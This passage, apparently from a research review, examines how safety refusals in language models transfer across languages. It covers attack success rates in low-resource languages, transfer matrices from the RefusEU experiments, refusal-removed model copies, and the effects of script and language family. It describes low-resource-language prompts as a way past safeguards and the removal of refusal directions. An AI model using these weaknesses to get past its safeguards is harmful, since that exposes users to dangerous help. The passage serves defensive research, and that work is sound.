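*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability*, presented at ICML 2026, makes the same argument using a different measure, the distance in representation space between harmful prompts and the region that harmless prompts occupy. The smaller this distance is in a language compared with English, the higher the attack success rate (ASR) tends to be. Training to reduce this gap with English brought the ASR in low-resource languages close to zero in Llama and Qwen2.5.

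Aziz and colleagues argue that the model usually represents the harm but fails to act on it. They computed one harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in all 23 languages they studied. They measured the separation with AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the model rarely refused. Harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, as in the toy example. Adding the direction restored many of the missing refusals, but low-resource languages needed more of it.

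The two accounts call for different data. If the model can't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in the target language, refusals in other languages help little, and pushing it to refuse more would also make it refuse more harmless requests. The developer would need varied data in the target language, including harmless prompts that look dangerous. If the model detects the harm but doesn't refuse, refusals in other languages can strengthen the link between detection and refusal, and a small amount of target-language data can correct the threshold for refusing. Aziz and colleagues recommend testing which problem a language has before buying data to fix it.

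An AUC of 0.85 is still too low for a safe model. If harmful and harmless scores both follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold set to refuse 10% of harmless prompts would refuse only 57% of harmful ones at an AUC of 0.85, compared with 95% at 0.98. A language near 0.85 would therefore need better separation between harmful and harmless prompts as well as a better threshold.

The AUC also depends on the choice of harmless prompts. Those in PolyRefuse are ordinary instructions, which differ from harmful requests in wording and topic as well as in harm. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained a classifier on internal states from English prompts and applied it to nine other languages, once with ordinary instructions as the harmless prompts and once with XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts resemble each other. The table shows the AUC in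 Qwen2.5-7B.

| Language | Ordinary harmless prompts | Look-alike harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The classifier was barely better than guessing on the look-alikes in Amharic, and a second model, Aya Expanse, gave similar results. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself gets worse in low-resource languages. They point out that resetting a threshold could still help, because even a weak signal can support a useful threshold.

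Part of the fall may have other causes. The harmful prompts changed along with the harmless ones, and a small translation model produced all the versions. A single mistranslated word can turn a harmless look-alike into a harmful request. Amharic had the worst translations, so its figure is the least certain. Poor translation is less likely to explain the result for Telugu, whose translations matched the English originals as well as the Arabic and Vietnamese ones did. Its AUC still fell by 0.21, compared with 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese.

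Both accounts are probably true. A model may recognise a blatantly harmful request in Telugu without refusing it, and fail to tell a subtler one from an innocent question. Even in the toy example, the second language has both lower scores and a smaller gap between its averages, 2.8 instead of 5. Whether that gap is wide enough to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones depends on how much the scores of individual prompts vary.

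The reason harmful prompts get through also differs between models. Aziz and colleagues built a classifier to detect harmful prompts in low-resource languages, and added the harmfulness direction whenever it flagged one. Among the harmful prompts that Gemma still didn't refuse, the classifier had missed 93.7%. For Qwen2.5, it had flagged 67.8% of such prompts, and the model had still not refused them. Llama's failures were split evenly between the two causes. A better detector would fix most of the remaining failures in Gemma but only about a third in Qwen2.5.

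On this evidence, transferred refusals should work best against obvious attacks. AdvBench consists largely of these, so tests that use it are likely to overstate how well a low-resource language is protected. To protect against subtler requests without much over-refusal, a developer will probably have to buy data in that language.

### When training in one language helps another

Miao and colleagues derive a condition for transfer from the mathematics of training. Let L_s be the loss on refusal data in the source language and L_t the loss on refusal data in the target language. Each loss has a gradient, g_s or g_t, which lists how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases. A training step on the source language moves the weights a small distance against its gradient:

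Δθ = −η g_s

where θ stands for the weights and η is the step size. For a small step, the change in the target's loss is each weight's movement multiplied by the target's slope for that weight, added up over all the weights:

ΔL_t ≈ g_t · Δθ = −η (g_t · g_s)

The target's loss therefore falls when g_t · g_s is positive, meaning that on balance the two languages' gradients push the weights in the same direction. A weight that affects the loss in only one of the languages adds nothing to the product. Miao and colleagues update only the English safety pathways and assume that each language's gradient is close to zero outside its own safety pathways, so only the shared pathways contribute to the product.

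If the training data also includes the target language, with weight α, the step becomes −η (g_s + α g_t) and the change is

ΔL_t ≈ −η (g_t · g_s + α ‖g_t‖²)

The new term can only lower the loss, whatever the source language does.

This example uses a model with three weights, a step size of 0.01 and an English gradient of (4, 2, 3). The third weight affects only English. The table shows the effect of one step on three target languages, first with English data alone and then with target-language data added at α = 1.

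| Target | Gradient g_t | g_t · g_s | ‖g_t‖² | Loss change, English only | Loss change, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1, 0) | 10 | 5 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| B | (1, −1, 0) | 2 | 2 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| C | (1, −3, 0) | −2 | 10 | +0.02 | −0.08 |

English data accounts for most of the reduction in loss in language A but slightly raises the loss in language C. All three languages share the same two weights with English, so sharing parts of the model is not enough for transfer. Training in each language must also change those parts in similar ways. A developer who can afford data in only one of the three should choose C, where it lowers the loss by an extra 0.10, compared with 0.05 in A and 0.02 in B.

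The product g_t · g_s is the same whichever language comes first, so from the same starting point, a small step on Swahili data should lower the English loss as much as a small step on English data lowers the Swahili loss. Transfer can still be unequal in practice, because training takes many steps and the gradients change along the way. A lower loss also doesn't always mean more refusals. If harmful prompts in one language already score just below the refusal threshold, a small improvement will make the model refuse many of them, but the same improvement may add no refusals in a language where prompts score far below it.

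Miao and colleagues support the condition with measurements of internal activity. They compared how strongly each neuron on the shared pathways distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts in English and in every other language. The patterns were more similar to English on these pathways than on random ones, and most similar in languages with more training text. This evidence is indirect, because two languages can have similar activity without having similar gradients.

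They also compared English-only refusal data with refusal data in a mix of languages, updating the same pathways each time. In Gemma, English data alone produced most of the drop in ASR that the mix did. It cut the average ASR on AdvBench-x from 3.8% to 1.2%, and the mix cut it to 0.2%. On MultiJail, the ASR fell from 12.3% to 3.9% with English alone and to 2.3% with the mix.

Qwen3 benefited much more from the other languages. Trained on English data alone, it had an ASR of 5.9% on AdvBench-x and 23.4% on MultiJail, compared with 1.8% and 8.3% when trained on the mix. The paper gives starting rates of 22.8% on AdvBench-x and 15.2% on MultiJail, but these are probably swapped, because elsewhere it reports 14.4% and 28.1% for the same untrained model on a slightly larger set of languages. If so, English data more than halved the ASR on AdvBench-x and barely changed it on MultiJail, rather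 than making it much worse there, as the printed rates would imply.

### Safety features tied to a language

Differences like the one between Gemma and Qwen3 may have to do with how closely a model ties safety to the language of the prompt. Upadhyaya and Sikdar studied this in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using eight languages. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal state into many simpler features, each with its own direction. In each layer, they picked the five features that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best identified the language, then measured how closely the two sets of directions matched.

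In the late layers, where the safety features are strongest, the average cosine similarity was 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen2.5, but about 0.1 for most languages in Gemma. This difference had an effect when the researchers suppressed the features linked to harmful answers in Hindi. All three models gave fewer harmful answers, but Llama and Qwen2.5 also wrote much less of their output in Hindi, while Gemma kept writing in Hindi. Judges rated 95% of Gemma's answers as highly fluent, compared with 76% for Llama and 79% for Qwen2.5.

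If a model's safety features are closely tied to one language, refusal training in that language is more likely to change something that other languages don't use. Gemma's safety features are the least tied to one language of the three models, and it also had the highest refusal rates in low-resource languages in Aziz and colleagues' tests. That result is consistent with this explanation, but three models are too few to rule out a coincidence. A developer can't assume that a transfer result from one model will hold in another.

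Another unexpected result is that the languages with the most similar safety features in Qwen2.5 were Arabic, Indonesian, Russian, Vietnamese and Chinese, which belong to five different families. English shared the least with the other languages in the late layers of all three models. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that the English direction works in almost every language, though that direction combines many features and Upadhyaya and Sikdar compared only the top five. These results give developers some reason to test whether refusals in another language would spread further than English ones.

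## Training on one European language and testing on twelve

To find out whether refusals transfer further from another language than from English, researchers can train one copy of a model per language and test every copy in all of them. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, did this with RefusEU, a dataset in twelve European languages. Two are Germanic (English and German), four Romance (French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese), four Slavic (Polish, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian) and two Baltic (Lithuanian and Latvian). In the smaller of their two models, training on English worked best overall, and it protected the Slavic languages better than training on other Slavic languages did. In the larger model, training on English alone left several languages poorly protected.

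### How RefusEU was built

To build RefusEU, Krasnodębska and colleagues wrote instructions in Polish covering 14 categories of harm and 10 styles of attack, and machine-translated them. Language models then used these instructions to write the harmful prompts directly in each language, so the prompts themselves are not translations. Llama-3.1-70B wrote the refusals, and a copy of it that no longer refuses wrote the harmful answers.

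Each language has 2,889 training pairs and 1,400 test prompts (100 for each category of harm). The prompts differ between languages, so a high attack success rate (ASR) in Latvian could partly mean that the Latvian prompts were harder to refuse. The test prompts also come from the same process as the training prompts, so the results show how refusal transfers for familiar kinds of attack, while real attackers may be more inventive.

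One researcher checked 100 pairs per language, after translating them into English by machine. All 1,200 refusals were genuine, but the share of harmful answers that were actually dangerous varied, from 96 of 100 in Polish to only 57 in German. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method used in this experiment, trains a model on the contrast between the two answers, so supposedly harmful answers that are actually harmless could make a language a weaker source. This can't be the main reason sources differ, though, because French and Latvian both had 63 dangerous answers out of 100, and French was the second-best source while Latvian was the worst.

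### Starting from a model without refusals

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has an ASR of 0.6% in English on these prompts and 34.6% in Latvian. More English data could hardly lower the English figure, and the effect of the new data would be difficult to separate from that of Meta's earlier safety training. Krasnodębska and colleagues therefore started from public 8B and 70B copies of Llama whose refusals other developers had removed. These copies had average ASRs of 59.4% and 67.9% respectively, which leaves room for improvement in every language, and the researchers can attribute the improvement to their own data.

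The drawback is that a model can stop refusing but keep some of what it learned in safety training. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing a single direction from a model's internal states stops most refusals. The model may still recognise harm in many languages, in which case a little English data could reconnect that knowledge to refusal in all of them.

Training on English data alone cut the 8B model's ASR in Slovenian from 58.2% to 2.1%, far below the 33.7% of Meta's own model. But 2,889 English examples may not have the same effect on a model that has never had any safety training.

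### Reading the transfer matrix

Krasnodębska and colleagues trained twelve copies of the 8B model, each on a single language. The table below shows part of the transfer matrix, with training languages in rows, test languages in columns and ASRs in percent. Cells where the two languages are the same are in bold. The last column is the average over all twelve test languages, including the five not shown.

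| Source | English | Spanish | Portuguese | Polish | Czech | Lithuanian | Latvian | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 74.7 | 73.5 | 70.2 | 79.0 | 58.8 | 41.9 | 53.9 | 59.4 |
| English | **0.9** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| French | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 7.3 | 3.5 |
| German | 3.9 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 15.1 | 16.3 | 5.8 |
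| Polish | 12.0 | 4.7 | 5.3 | **3.4** | 5.6 | 14.7 | 19.6 | 8.1 |
| Spanish | 6.6 | **0.8** | 1.9 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 18.0 | 23.8 | 8.3 |
| Czech | 10.5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 3.9 | **1.2** | 16.1 | 18.8 | 8.3 |
| Slovenian | 18.2 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 10.9 | 7.5 | 16.4 | 18.9 | 10.8 |
| Italian | 3.7 | 12.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 25.8 | 10.8 |
| Slovak | 17.6 | 10.1 | 9.4 | 12.8 | 4.6 | 16.6 | 17.5 | 11.2 |
| Portuguese | 5.3 | 2.1 | **4.9** | 6.4 | 7.8 | 20.9 | 26.1 | 11.5 |
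| Lithuanian | 26.6 | 18.6 | 14.9 | 20.3 | 15.1 | **5.0** | 13.8 | 15.1 |
| Latvian | 35.0 | 26.1 | 22.1 | 33.0 | 23.9 | 18.0 | **8.1** | 20.8 |
| Average of the 12 sources | 11.8 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 13.2 | 16.8 | 9.7 |

For example, the cell in the Portuguese row and the Spanish column shows that the model trained on Portuguese refusals gave harmful answers to 2.1% of Spanish prompts. Without any refusal data the rate was 73.5%, so transfer from Portuguese lowered it by about 71 percentage points. Each row shows how useful one language is as a source, and the lowest value in a column identifies the source that best protects that target language.

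Refusal transferred between all the languages to some extent. Even training on Latvian, the weakest source, cut the average ASR by about two thirds. English was the strongest source, with an average ASR of 2.5%, followed by French with 3.5%.

Only English, German, French and Czech had their lowest ASR after training on their own data. For each of the other eight languages, the lowest ASR came from training on English or French data. Latvian, for instance, had an ASR of 6.2% after training on English data, compared with 8.1% after training on Latvian data.

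English training lowered the ASR on Latvian prompts by 48 points, and Latvian training lowered the ASR on English prompts by 40 points. Transfer looks more lopsided in the table's final rates, which were 6.2% for Latvian prompts and 35.0% for English prompts, partly because the English ASR started out higher.

With 1,400 prompts, the sampling margin of error is about ±0.8 points for an ASR of 2.5% and about ±2 points for an ASR of 20%. The variation between training runs is unknown because the researchers trained only one model per language. They also report the Polish ASR of Meta's own 8B model as 2.3% in one table and 13.2% in another. A gap of a point or two is therefore a poor reason to prefer one source language over another.

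### Do related languages protect each other?

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that refusal transfers better between closely related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. NASK, the Polish research institute where two of them work, makes the same claim on the project's website. The paper's evidence is that the ASRs of related languages rise and fall together from one training run to the next.

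However, that isn't specific to related languages. Across the twelve runs, the Polish ASRs have a correlation of 0.94 with the Czech ASRs and 0.95 with the Spanish ASRs. Even if Polish and Czech did respond alike to the same sources, that wouldn't mean training in Polish protects Czech.

The cells for related pairs are a more direct test, and at first they seem to contradict the claim. When the source was another Slavic language, the average ASR in the Slavic languages was 8.0%, compared with 3.1% when the source was English or German and 1.8% when it was French. Lithuanian is Latvian's closest relative in the table, but training on Lithuanian gave an ASR of 13.8% in Latvian, more than double the 6.2% from training on English.

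This comparison is unfair to Lithuanian, which is a weak source for almost every target, and Latvian is a difficult target for almost every source. A fairer question is whether a pair does better than those two facts would predict. The expected ASR is

E = R + C − M

where R is the source's average over all targets, C is the target's average over all sources, and M is the average of the whole matrix, 9.7%. From Lithuanian to Latvian, the expected ASR is 15.1 + 16.8 − 9.7 = 22.2%. The actual ASR was 8.4 points lower. Using drops from the starting rates instead of ASRs would give the same difference, since every source in a column starts from the same rate.

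The next table applies this to ten related pairs. A negative difference means the source protected the target better than expected. The differences come from unrounded figures.

| Source and target | Actual ASR | Expected ASR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian to Latvian | 13.8% | 22.2% | −8.4 |
| Portuguese to Spanish | 2.1% | 9.6% | −7.5 |
| Latvian to Lithuanian | 18.0% | 24.4% | −6.3 |
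| Slovak to Czech | 4.6% | 8.8% | −4.2 |
| Czech to Polish | 3.9% | 8.0% | −4.1 |
| Spanish to Portuguese | 1.9% | 5.4% | −3.4 |
| Czech to Slovak | 6.1% | 9.1% | −3.0 |
| Polish to Czech | 5.6% | 5.7% | −0.1 |
| Slovak to Slovenian | 17.1% | 10.6% | +6.5 |
| French to Italian | 13.4% | 3.7% | +9.6 |

So the claim holds to some extent for very close pairs. Lithuanian and Latvian do better than expected in both directions, as do Spanish and Portuguese, and Czech and Slovak. Belonging to the same family helps much less. Averaged over all twelve pairings within each family, the advantage is about one point for the Slavic languages and nothing for the Romance ones, where training on French transfers unusually poorly to Italian. Polish to Czech, one of the researchers' own examples, shows no advantage either, although Czech to Polish does.

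The advantage of the closest pairs doesn't depend on the exact formula. The averages include the cells where source and target are the same, which lower the expected values. Fitting the formula without those cells raises the advantage to 11.0 points for Lithuanian to Latvian and 7.7 for Portuguese to Spanish. If the source and target effects multiply rather than add (E = R × C / M), the ASR is about half the expected value for Lithuanian to Latvian and less than a quarter of it for Portuguese to Spanish.

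Lithuanian and Latvian are also both small languages, but that doesn't seem to explain the transfer between them. The four Slavic languages have less online text than English or Spanish too, yet training on them protects the two Baltic languages about 2.4 points worse than expected.

Some pairs from different families also exceed expectation by a wide margin, including Italian to English (9.2 points) and Latvian to German (7.0). Relatedness is evidently not the only cause of differences this large, so a single pair is weak evidence that relatedness helps transfer.

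For a developer buying data in one language, the strength of the source matters more than how closely it is related to the target languages. The sources' average ASRs span 18 points, while the largest bonus for a related pair is about 8. A weak source gives weak protection even to its closest relative. Choosing several languages is a different problem because their protection can overlap.

All twelve languages use the Latin alphabet and belong to the Indo-European family, so the matrix can't show how well refusal transfers between scripts or between languages as distant as Spanish and Turkish.

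### When the model answers in the wrong language

The 8B model often didn't answer Slovak prompts in Slovak, so a low ASR in Slovak doesn't necessarily mean that the model refuses in Slovak. Krasnodębska and colleagues measured language consistency, the share of answers written in the language of the prompt. After English-only training, it fell from 73.8% to 23.4% in Slovak and from 88.1% to 44.6% in German. Training on data in all twelve languages gave higher consistency than English-only training in most of the Slavic and Baltic languages, but only 22.3% of answers to French prompts were in French.

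DPO may help explain why even the model trained on German refusals answered only 17% of German prompts in German. DPO compares a refusal with a harmful answer, and in RefusEU both are in the same language, so the loss doesn't reward the model for using that language. Training can lower the probability of both answers, as long as it lowers the harmful one's more, and an answer in another language may then become the most likely.

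The starting model probably matters too. Krasnodębska and colleagues describe it as Llama 3.1, but the copy they link to descends from a merge of nine variants of the older Llama 3, which mlabonne (2024) describes in *Daredevil-8B*. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) found that Llama 3 8B answered entirely in the right language only 36.5% of the time across 15 languages. When it didn't, it mostly switched to English. Llama 3.1 8B was close to perfect. Before its refusal training, the merged model was much better than Llama 3 at staying in the right language, but it may have kept some of the tendency to switch.

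Answering in the wrong language seems to affect the results in the matrix. For the eight non-Slavic source languages, the table below shows how often each model answered Slavic prompts in the right language, along with its ASRs in English and the four Slavic languages.

| Source | Slavic prompts answered in the right language | ASR in English | Average ASR in Slavic languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian | 7% | 26.6% | 16.0% |
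| German | 8% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| French | 12% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Latvian | 20% | 35.0% | 24.7% |
| Spanish | 37% | 6.6% | 7.2% |
| English | 46% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Portuguese | 76% | 5.3% | 13.5% |
| Italian | 84% | 3.7% | 13.1% |

The models trained on Italian and Portuguese mostly answered in the language of the prompt, and they were much less safe in the Slavic languages than in English. The models trained on German and French rarely answered in the prompt's language, and their Slavic ASRs were close to their English ones. The models trained on Lithuanian and Latvian also switched languages most of the time, but they were already unsafe in English.

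A likely explanation is that many of the models were answering Slavic prompts in English. If so, the protection in Polish or Slovak came largely from the model's safety in English, and French may rank second partly because training on it made models answer in a language other than the user's. The pattern is based on only eight models, and Krasnodębska and colleagues don't report which languages the answers switched to. They do warn that making a small model keep to the user's language can reduce its safety, which fits the pattern.

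The model trained on Portuguese answered 99.4% of Spanish prompts in Spanish, so it seems to have learned to refuse in Spanish. The model trained on Lithuanian answered only 10.9% of Latvian prompts in Latvian, so its advantage on Latvian prompts may have little to do with the similarity of the two languages.

The safety classifiers that judged the answers may add to the effect. The two main judges were Llama Guard 3 8B and PolyGuard, and GPT-4o-mini decided only the cases where they disagreed. Llama Guard supports no Slavic or Baltic languages, according to Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B*. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that PolyGuard's training data includes Polish and Czech but not Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian or Latvian. Neither main judge was trained specifically on those last four of the twelve languages, and both may judge an English answer more accurately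 than a Slovak one.

A refusal in English still withholds the harmful help. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b almost always refuses with the same English sentence, and its ASR was below 2% in all twelve languages. But a person who wrote in Slovak may not understand why the model declined, and answering in English also makes responses to ordinary requests worse. Krasnodębska and colleagues gave each model 50 everyday tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence, and had another model score the answers from 1 to 5 for correctness. In the Slavic and Baltic languages, the 8B model's average fell from 2.05 to 1.14 after English-only training, and to 1.71 after training on data in all twelve languages.

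### The larger model needs more languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained both models on mixtures of languages. The table gives average ASRs across all twelve languages and across the six Slavic and Baltic ones.

| Training data | Pairs | 8B, all languages | 8B, Slavic and Baltic | 70B, all languages | 70B, Slavic and Baltic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 59.4% | 59.0% | 67.9% | 68.7% |
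| English only | 2,889 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 5.1% | 9.1% |
| Germanic and Romance languages | 17,334 | 3.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 3.5% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Meta's own safety training | Not stated | 10.3% | 18.5% | 3.0% | 4.4% |

Training on all twelve languages gave the lowest ASR at 70B, but at 8B it gave the highest average ASR of the four mixtures, despite using twelve times as much data as English-only training. The researchers' own figures therefore contradict their statement, repeated by NASK, that it gave the lowest ASR at both sizes. The 8B model also did worse with all twelve languages on RTP-LX, a separate test of toxic output, where its ASR was 2.2%, compared with 1.0% after English-only training. The difference is small enough that another training run might reverse it, but there is no sign that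 the extra languages made the 8B model safer.

At 70B, the extra languages made a large difference. After English-only training, the ASR was 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Adding German and the Romance languages lowered the Slovenian ASR to 11.1%, and adding the Slavic and Baltic languages, including Slovenian itself, lowered it to 1.5%. English-only training left the model less safe in Slovenian than Meta's own version, which had an ASR of 7.4%.

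English data was still useful in the mixture. When the researchers left it out, the 70B model's ASR in Polish rose from 0.6% to 8.3%, although the Polish data was the same.

Language consistency may explain the reversal. The 70B model answered almost every prompt in the right language, whatever its training data. It couldn't become safer in Slovenian by switching to English, so it had to apply what it learned from English refusals while writing in Slovenian. The 8B model could avoid much of this by switching languages.

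If that is the reason, size may not be the cause. The 8B model descends from Llama 3 and the 70B model from Llama 3.1, and those versions differ in language switching even at the same size. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) reports that Llama 3 70B answered entirely in the right language 46% of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B 99% of the time. The 70B starting model had also written the harmful answers in RefusEU, so it trained on its own answers, while the 8B model trained on another model's. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with two sizes of the same Llama version.

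The 70B results are the better guide for a developer with a recent model that answers reliably in the user's language. They suggest that training on English refusals alone is not enough, even for languages with a fair amount of text. *PL-Guard* (2025), a Polish safety test, classes Polish as medium-resource, and the six Slavic and Baltic languages all have far more text online than Yoruba or Amharic.

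But the researchers trained the 70B model only on the four mixtures, so there is no 70B matrix. It is unknown whether English would still be the best single source at that size, or whether Czech data would protect Slovak better than English data does. The mixtures also differ in the amount of data, so part of the advantage of training on all twelve languages may come from having 34,668 pairs instead of 2,889. A developer with only 2,889 pairs can't tell from this experiment whether to spread them over several languages.

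Krasnodębska and colleagues didn't test whether training made the models refuse too much at either size. Over-refusal is a risk because RefusEU pairs every training prompt with a refusal and contains no harmless prompts. Scores on Global MMLU, a multilingual test of general knowledge, mostly fell by less than 0.6 points, but its multiple-choice questions rarely look dangerous enough to set off a refusal. On the everyday tasks, the 70B model's correctness score in the Slavic and Baltic languages fell from 4.15 to 3.48 after training on English only and to 3.31 after training on all twelve languages. The twelve-language mixture had the lowest ASR but also the largest drop in correctness in these languages.

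## Whether a shared family or script carries protection

The European experiment covered only languages in the Latin alphabet. A developer who buys refusal data in Hindi or Russian also needs to know whether the refusals transfer to Urdu, which is close to Hindi but uses a different script, and to Tajik, which uses Cyrillic like Russian but is only distantly related to it. Most of the evidence on such cases comes from finished models and safety classifiers. It suggests that a related language or a familiar script gives little protection by itself when the model has seen little text in a language, and that protection can weaken when the same language is written in a different script.

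### Telling the three apart

Family, script and amount of training text usually vary together. Spanish and Portuguese have a common ancestor, the same alphabet and a lot of text online, so strong refusal transfer between them could come from any of the three. To isolate the effect of one, a researcher has to vary it and hold the other two constant.

| Factor | Comparison that isolates it | Example |
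|---|---|---|
| Family | Two sources with the same script and similar amounts of text, only one of them related to the target | Train on Czech or Hungarian, test in Slovak |
| Script | One language in two scripts | Train on Serbian in Latin letters, test in Cyrillic |
| Amount of text | Two targets equally close to the source and in the same script, one with more text | Train on Russian, test in Ukrainian and Belarusian |

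Serbian suits the script comparison because, according to *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), its speakers use Latin and Cyrillic about equally, so a model has probably been trained on plenty of each. That paper examines how a model represents ordinary Serbian sentences, not whether it refuses harmful requests. *How Transliterations Improve Crosslingual Alignment* (2024) uses Hindi and Urdu, which are mostly mutually intelligible but are written in the Devanagari and Arabic scripts. Hindi also has more text online, so a safety gap between the two could come from the difference in script or in the amount of text.

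Refusal rates in a finished model are weaker evidence than any of these experiments because developers rarely disclose which languages their safety data covers. A high refusal rate in Marathi might come from Hindi refusals in that data or from Marathi ones.

### Three languages in Cyrillic

Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik all use Cyrillic, but only Belarusian is closely related to Russian. Bashkir is a Turkic language, and Tajik is largely mutually intelligible with Persian, which uses the Arabic script. Ivanova tested Qwen2.5-14B on harmful prompts in all three, with English and Yoruba for comparison. In the table, compliance is the share of prompts the model did not refuse, and resource class uses the 0-to-5 scale that Joshi and colleagues introduced in 2020.

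| Language | Family or branch | Script | Resource class | Native speakers | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Germanic | Latin | 5 | 380 million | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | Slavic | Cyrillic | 3 | 5.1 million | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | Niger-Congo | Latin | 2 | 47 million | 61.5% |
| Bashkir | Turkic | Cyrillic | 1 | 1.1 million | 87.9% |
| Tajik | Iranian | Cyrillic | 1 | 8.4 million | 92.0% |

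Sharing a script with Russian did not protect Bashkir or Tajik, and being closely related to Persian did not protect Tajik. The model complied more often in both languages than in Yoruba, which has no large relative. Compliance follows the order of the resource classes, but the number of speakers predicts it poorly.

Belarusian is the best protected of the three, but it is both close to Russian and two resource classes above the others, so its result doesn't separate the effect of kinship from that of resources. Ivanova also didn't include Russian or Persian in the comparison. If Qwen2.5 refuses poorly in Persian, Tajik's kinship with Persian would give it little protection.

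Another possibility is that kinship helps only when the script matches too. Belarusian is related to Russian and shares its script. Tajik is related to Persian but written in Cyrillic, like Russian, so a Tajik word shares no letters with its Persian equivalent. Testing the same Tajik prompts in Persian script would show whether the script matters.

The compliance rates somewhat overstate the harm. In Belarusian, the model failed to refuse about 24% of prompts, but the attack success rate (ASR) was about 16%. The quality of the translations is also uncertain, because Ivanova checked the machine translations through knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian rather than native knowledge of the three languages, and was least confident about Bashkir.

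Ivanova also computed a refusal direction in each language and measured how well it controlled refusals in the others. The English and Belarusian directions worked in most of the languages. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had little reliable effect in any language, including each other's. A shared script made no visible difference, as the Belarusian direction had its weakest effect on Bashkir, which is also written in Cyrillic.

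In a finished model, a poorly protected language therefore seems to have little refusal behaviour to transfer. Training on Bashkir refusals might create some, but this experiment didn't test that. The choice of layer may also have hidden part of the effect. Ivanova took the directions from layer 30, but Bashkir's refusal signal was most similar to English's around layers 35 to 40, and Tajik's around layers 20 to 25.

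### Relatives with unequal protection

Indian languages offer more combinations of family and script. For *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) translated 280 harmful prompts into five Indian languages and had students who speak those languages correct the translations. The table gives averages for the open models GPT-OSS 20B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-32B.

| Language | Family or branch | Script | Refusal rate | ASR |
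|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Indo-Aryan | Devanagari | 43.8% | 6.1% |
| Marathi | Indo-Aryan | Devanagari | 40.7% | 10.4% |
| Assamese | Indo-Aryan | Bengali–Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% |
| Gujarati | Indo-Aryan | Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Kannada | Dravidian | Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% |

Gujarati did as badly as Kannada, even though Gujarati is related to Hindi and Kannada isn't. The amount of text online doesn't explain Gujarati's result well, because Assamese has much less text and its attack success rate (ASR) is less than half of Gujarati's.

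The results fit the idea that a language benefits from a larger relative in the same script. Marathi shares Devanagari with Hindi, and Assamese shares most of its letters with Bengali, while Gujarati and Kannada have their own scripts. But the pattern covers only five languages, and much of it comes from one model. Llama's ASR exceeded 45% in both Gujarati and Kannada, which leaves an average of about 10% at most for the other two models.

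The refusal rates also need careful interpretation. Shukla and colleagues found that 56% of English answers were neither refusals nor harmful, about the same share as in Gujarati. Yet they treat the share in Indian languages, which was half or more, as a sign that safety training breaks down outside English.

Having a separate script is not always a disadvantage. *SEA-Guard* (2026) reports F1 scores for safety classifiers in several Asian languages. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe, with recall R, the share of unsafe prompts that the classifier flags:

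F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score runs from 0 to 1 but is usually written as 0 to 100. Llama Guard 3 8B scored 74.3 in Tamil and 74.0 in Thai, which have their own scripts, and 73.4 in Malay and 72.4 in Tagalog, which use Latin letters. It scored much lower in Burmese, which also has its own script, at 56.6. ShieldGemma 9B showed the same pattern, scoring between 60 and 64 in the other four languages and 41.5 in Burmese.

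Evidence from African languages suggests that protection depends on how much text a language has. In *TukaBench* (2026), a test built around African settings, the better-resourced languages in Latin script had fewer answers that were harmful or missed the point. Amharic, the only language in the test with another script, broke the pattern with more answers that missed the point. *TukaBench* suggests that models split the Amharic script into too many fragments, but with only one such language, the test can't separate the effect of script from that of Amharic's other distinctive features.

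Inefficient encoding can't fully explain weak protection. Nawal and colleagues point out that Igbo uses Latin letters and needs about as many bytes per character as English, yet it had one of the largest increases in harmful page requests.

A direct test of transfer within the Bantu group would now be easy to run. *AfriGuard* has training and test data in Shona, Swahili and Zulu, so a developer could train a model on Swahili refusals alone and measure how often it refuses in Shona and Zulu.

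### Thirteen languages for a hundred

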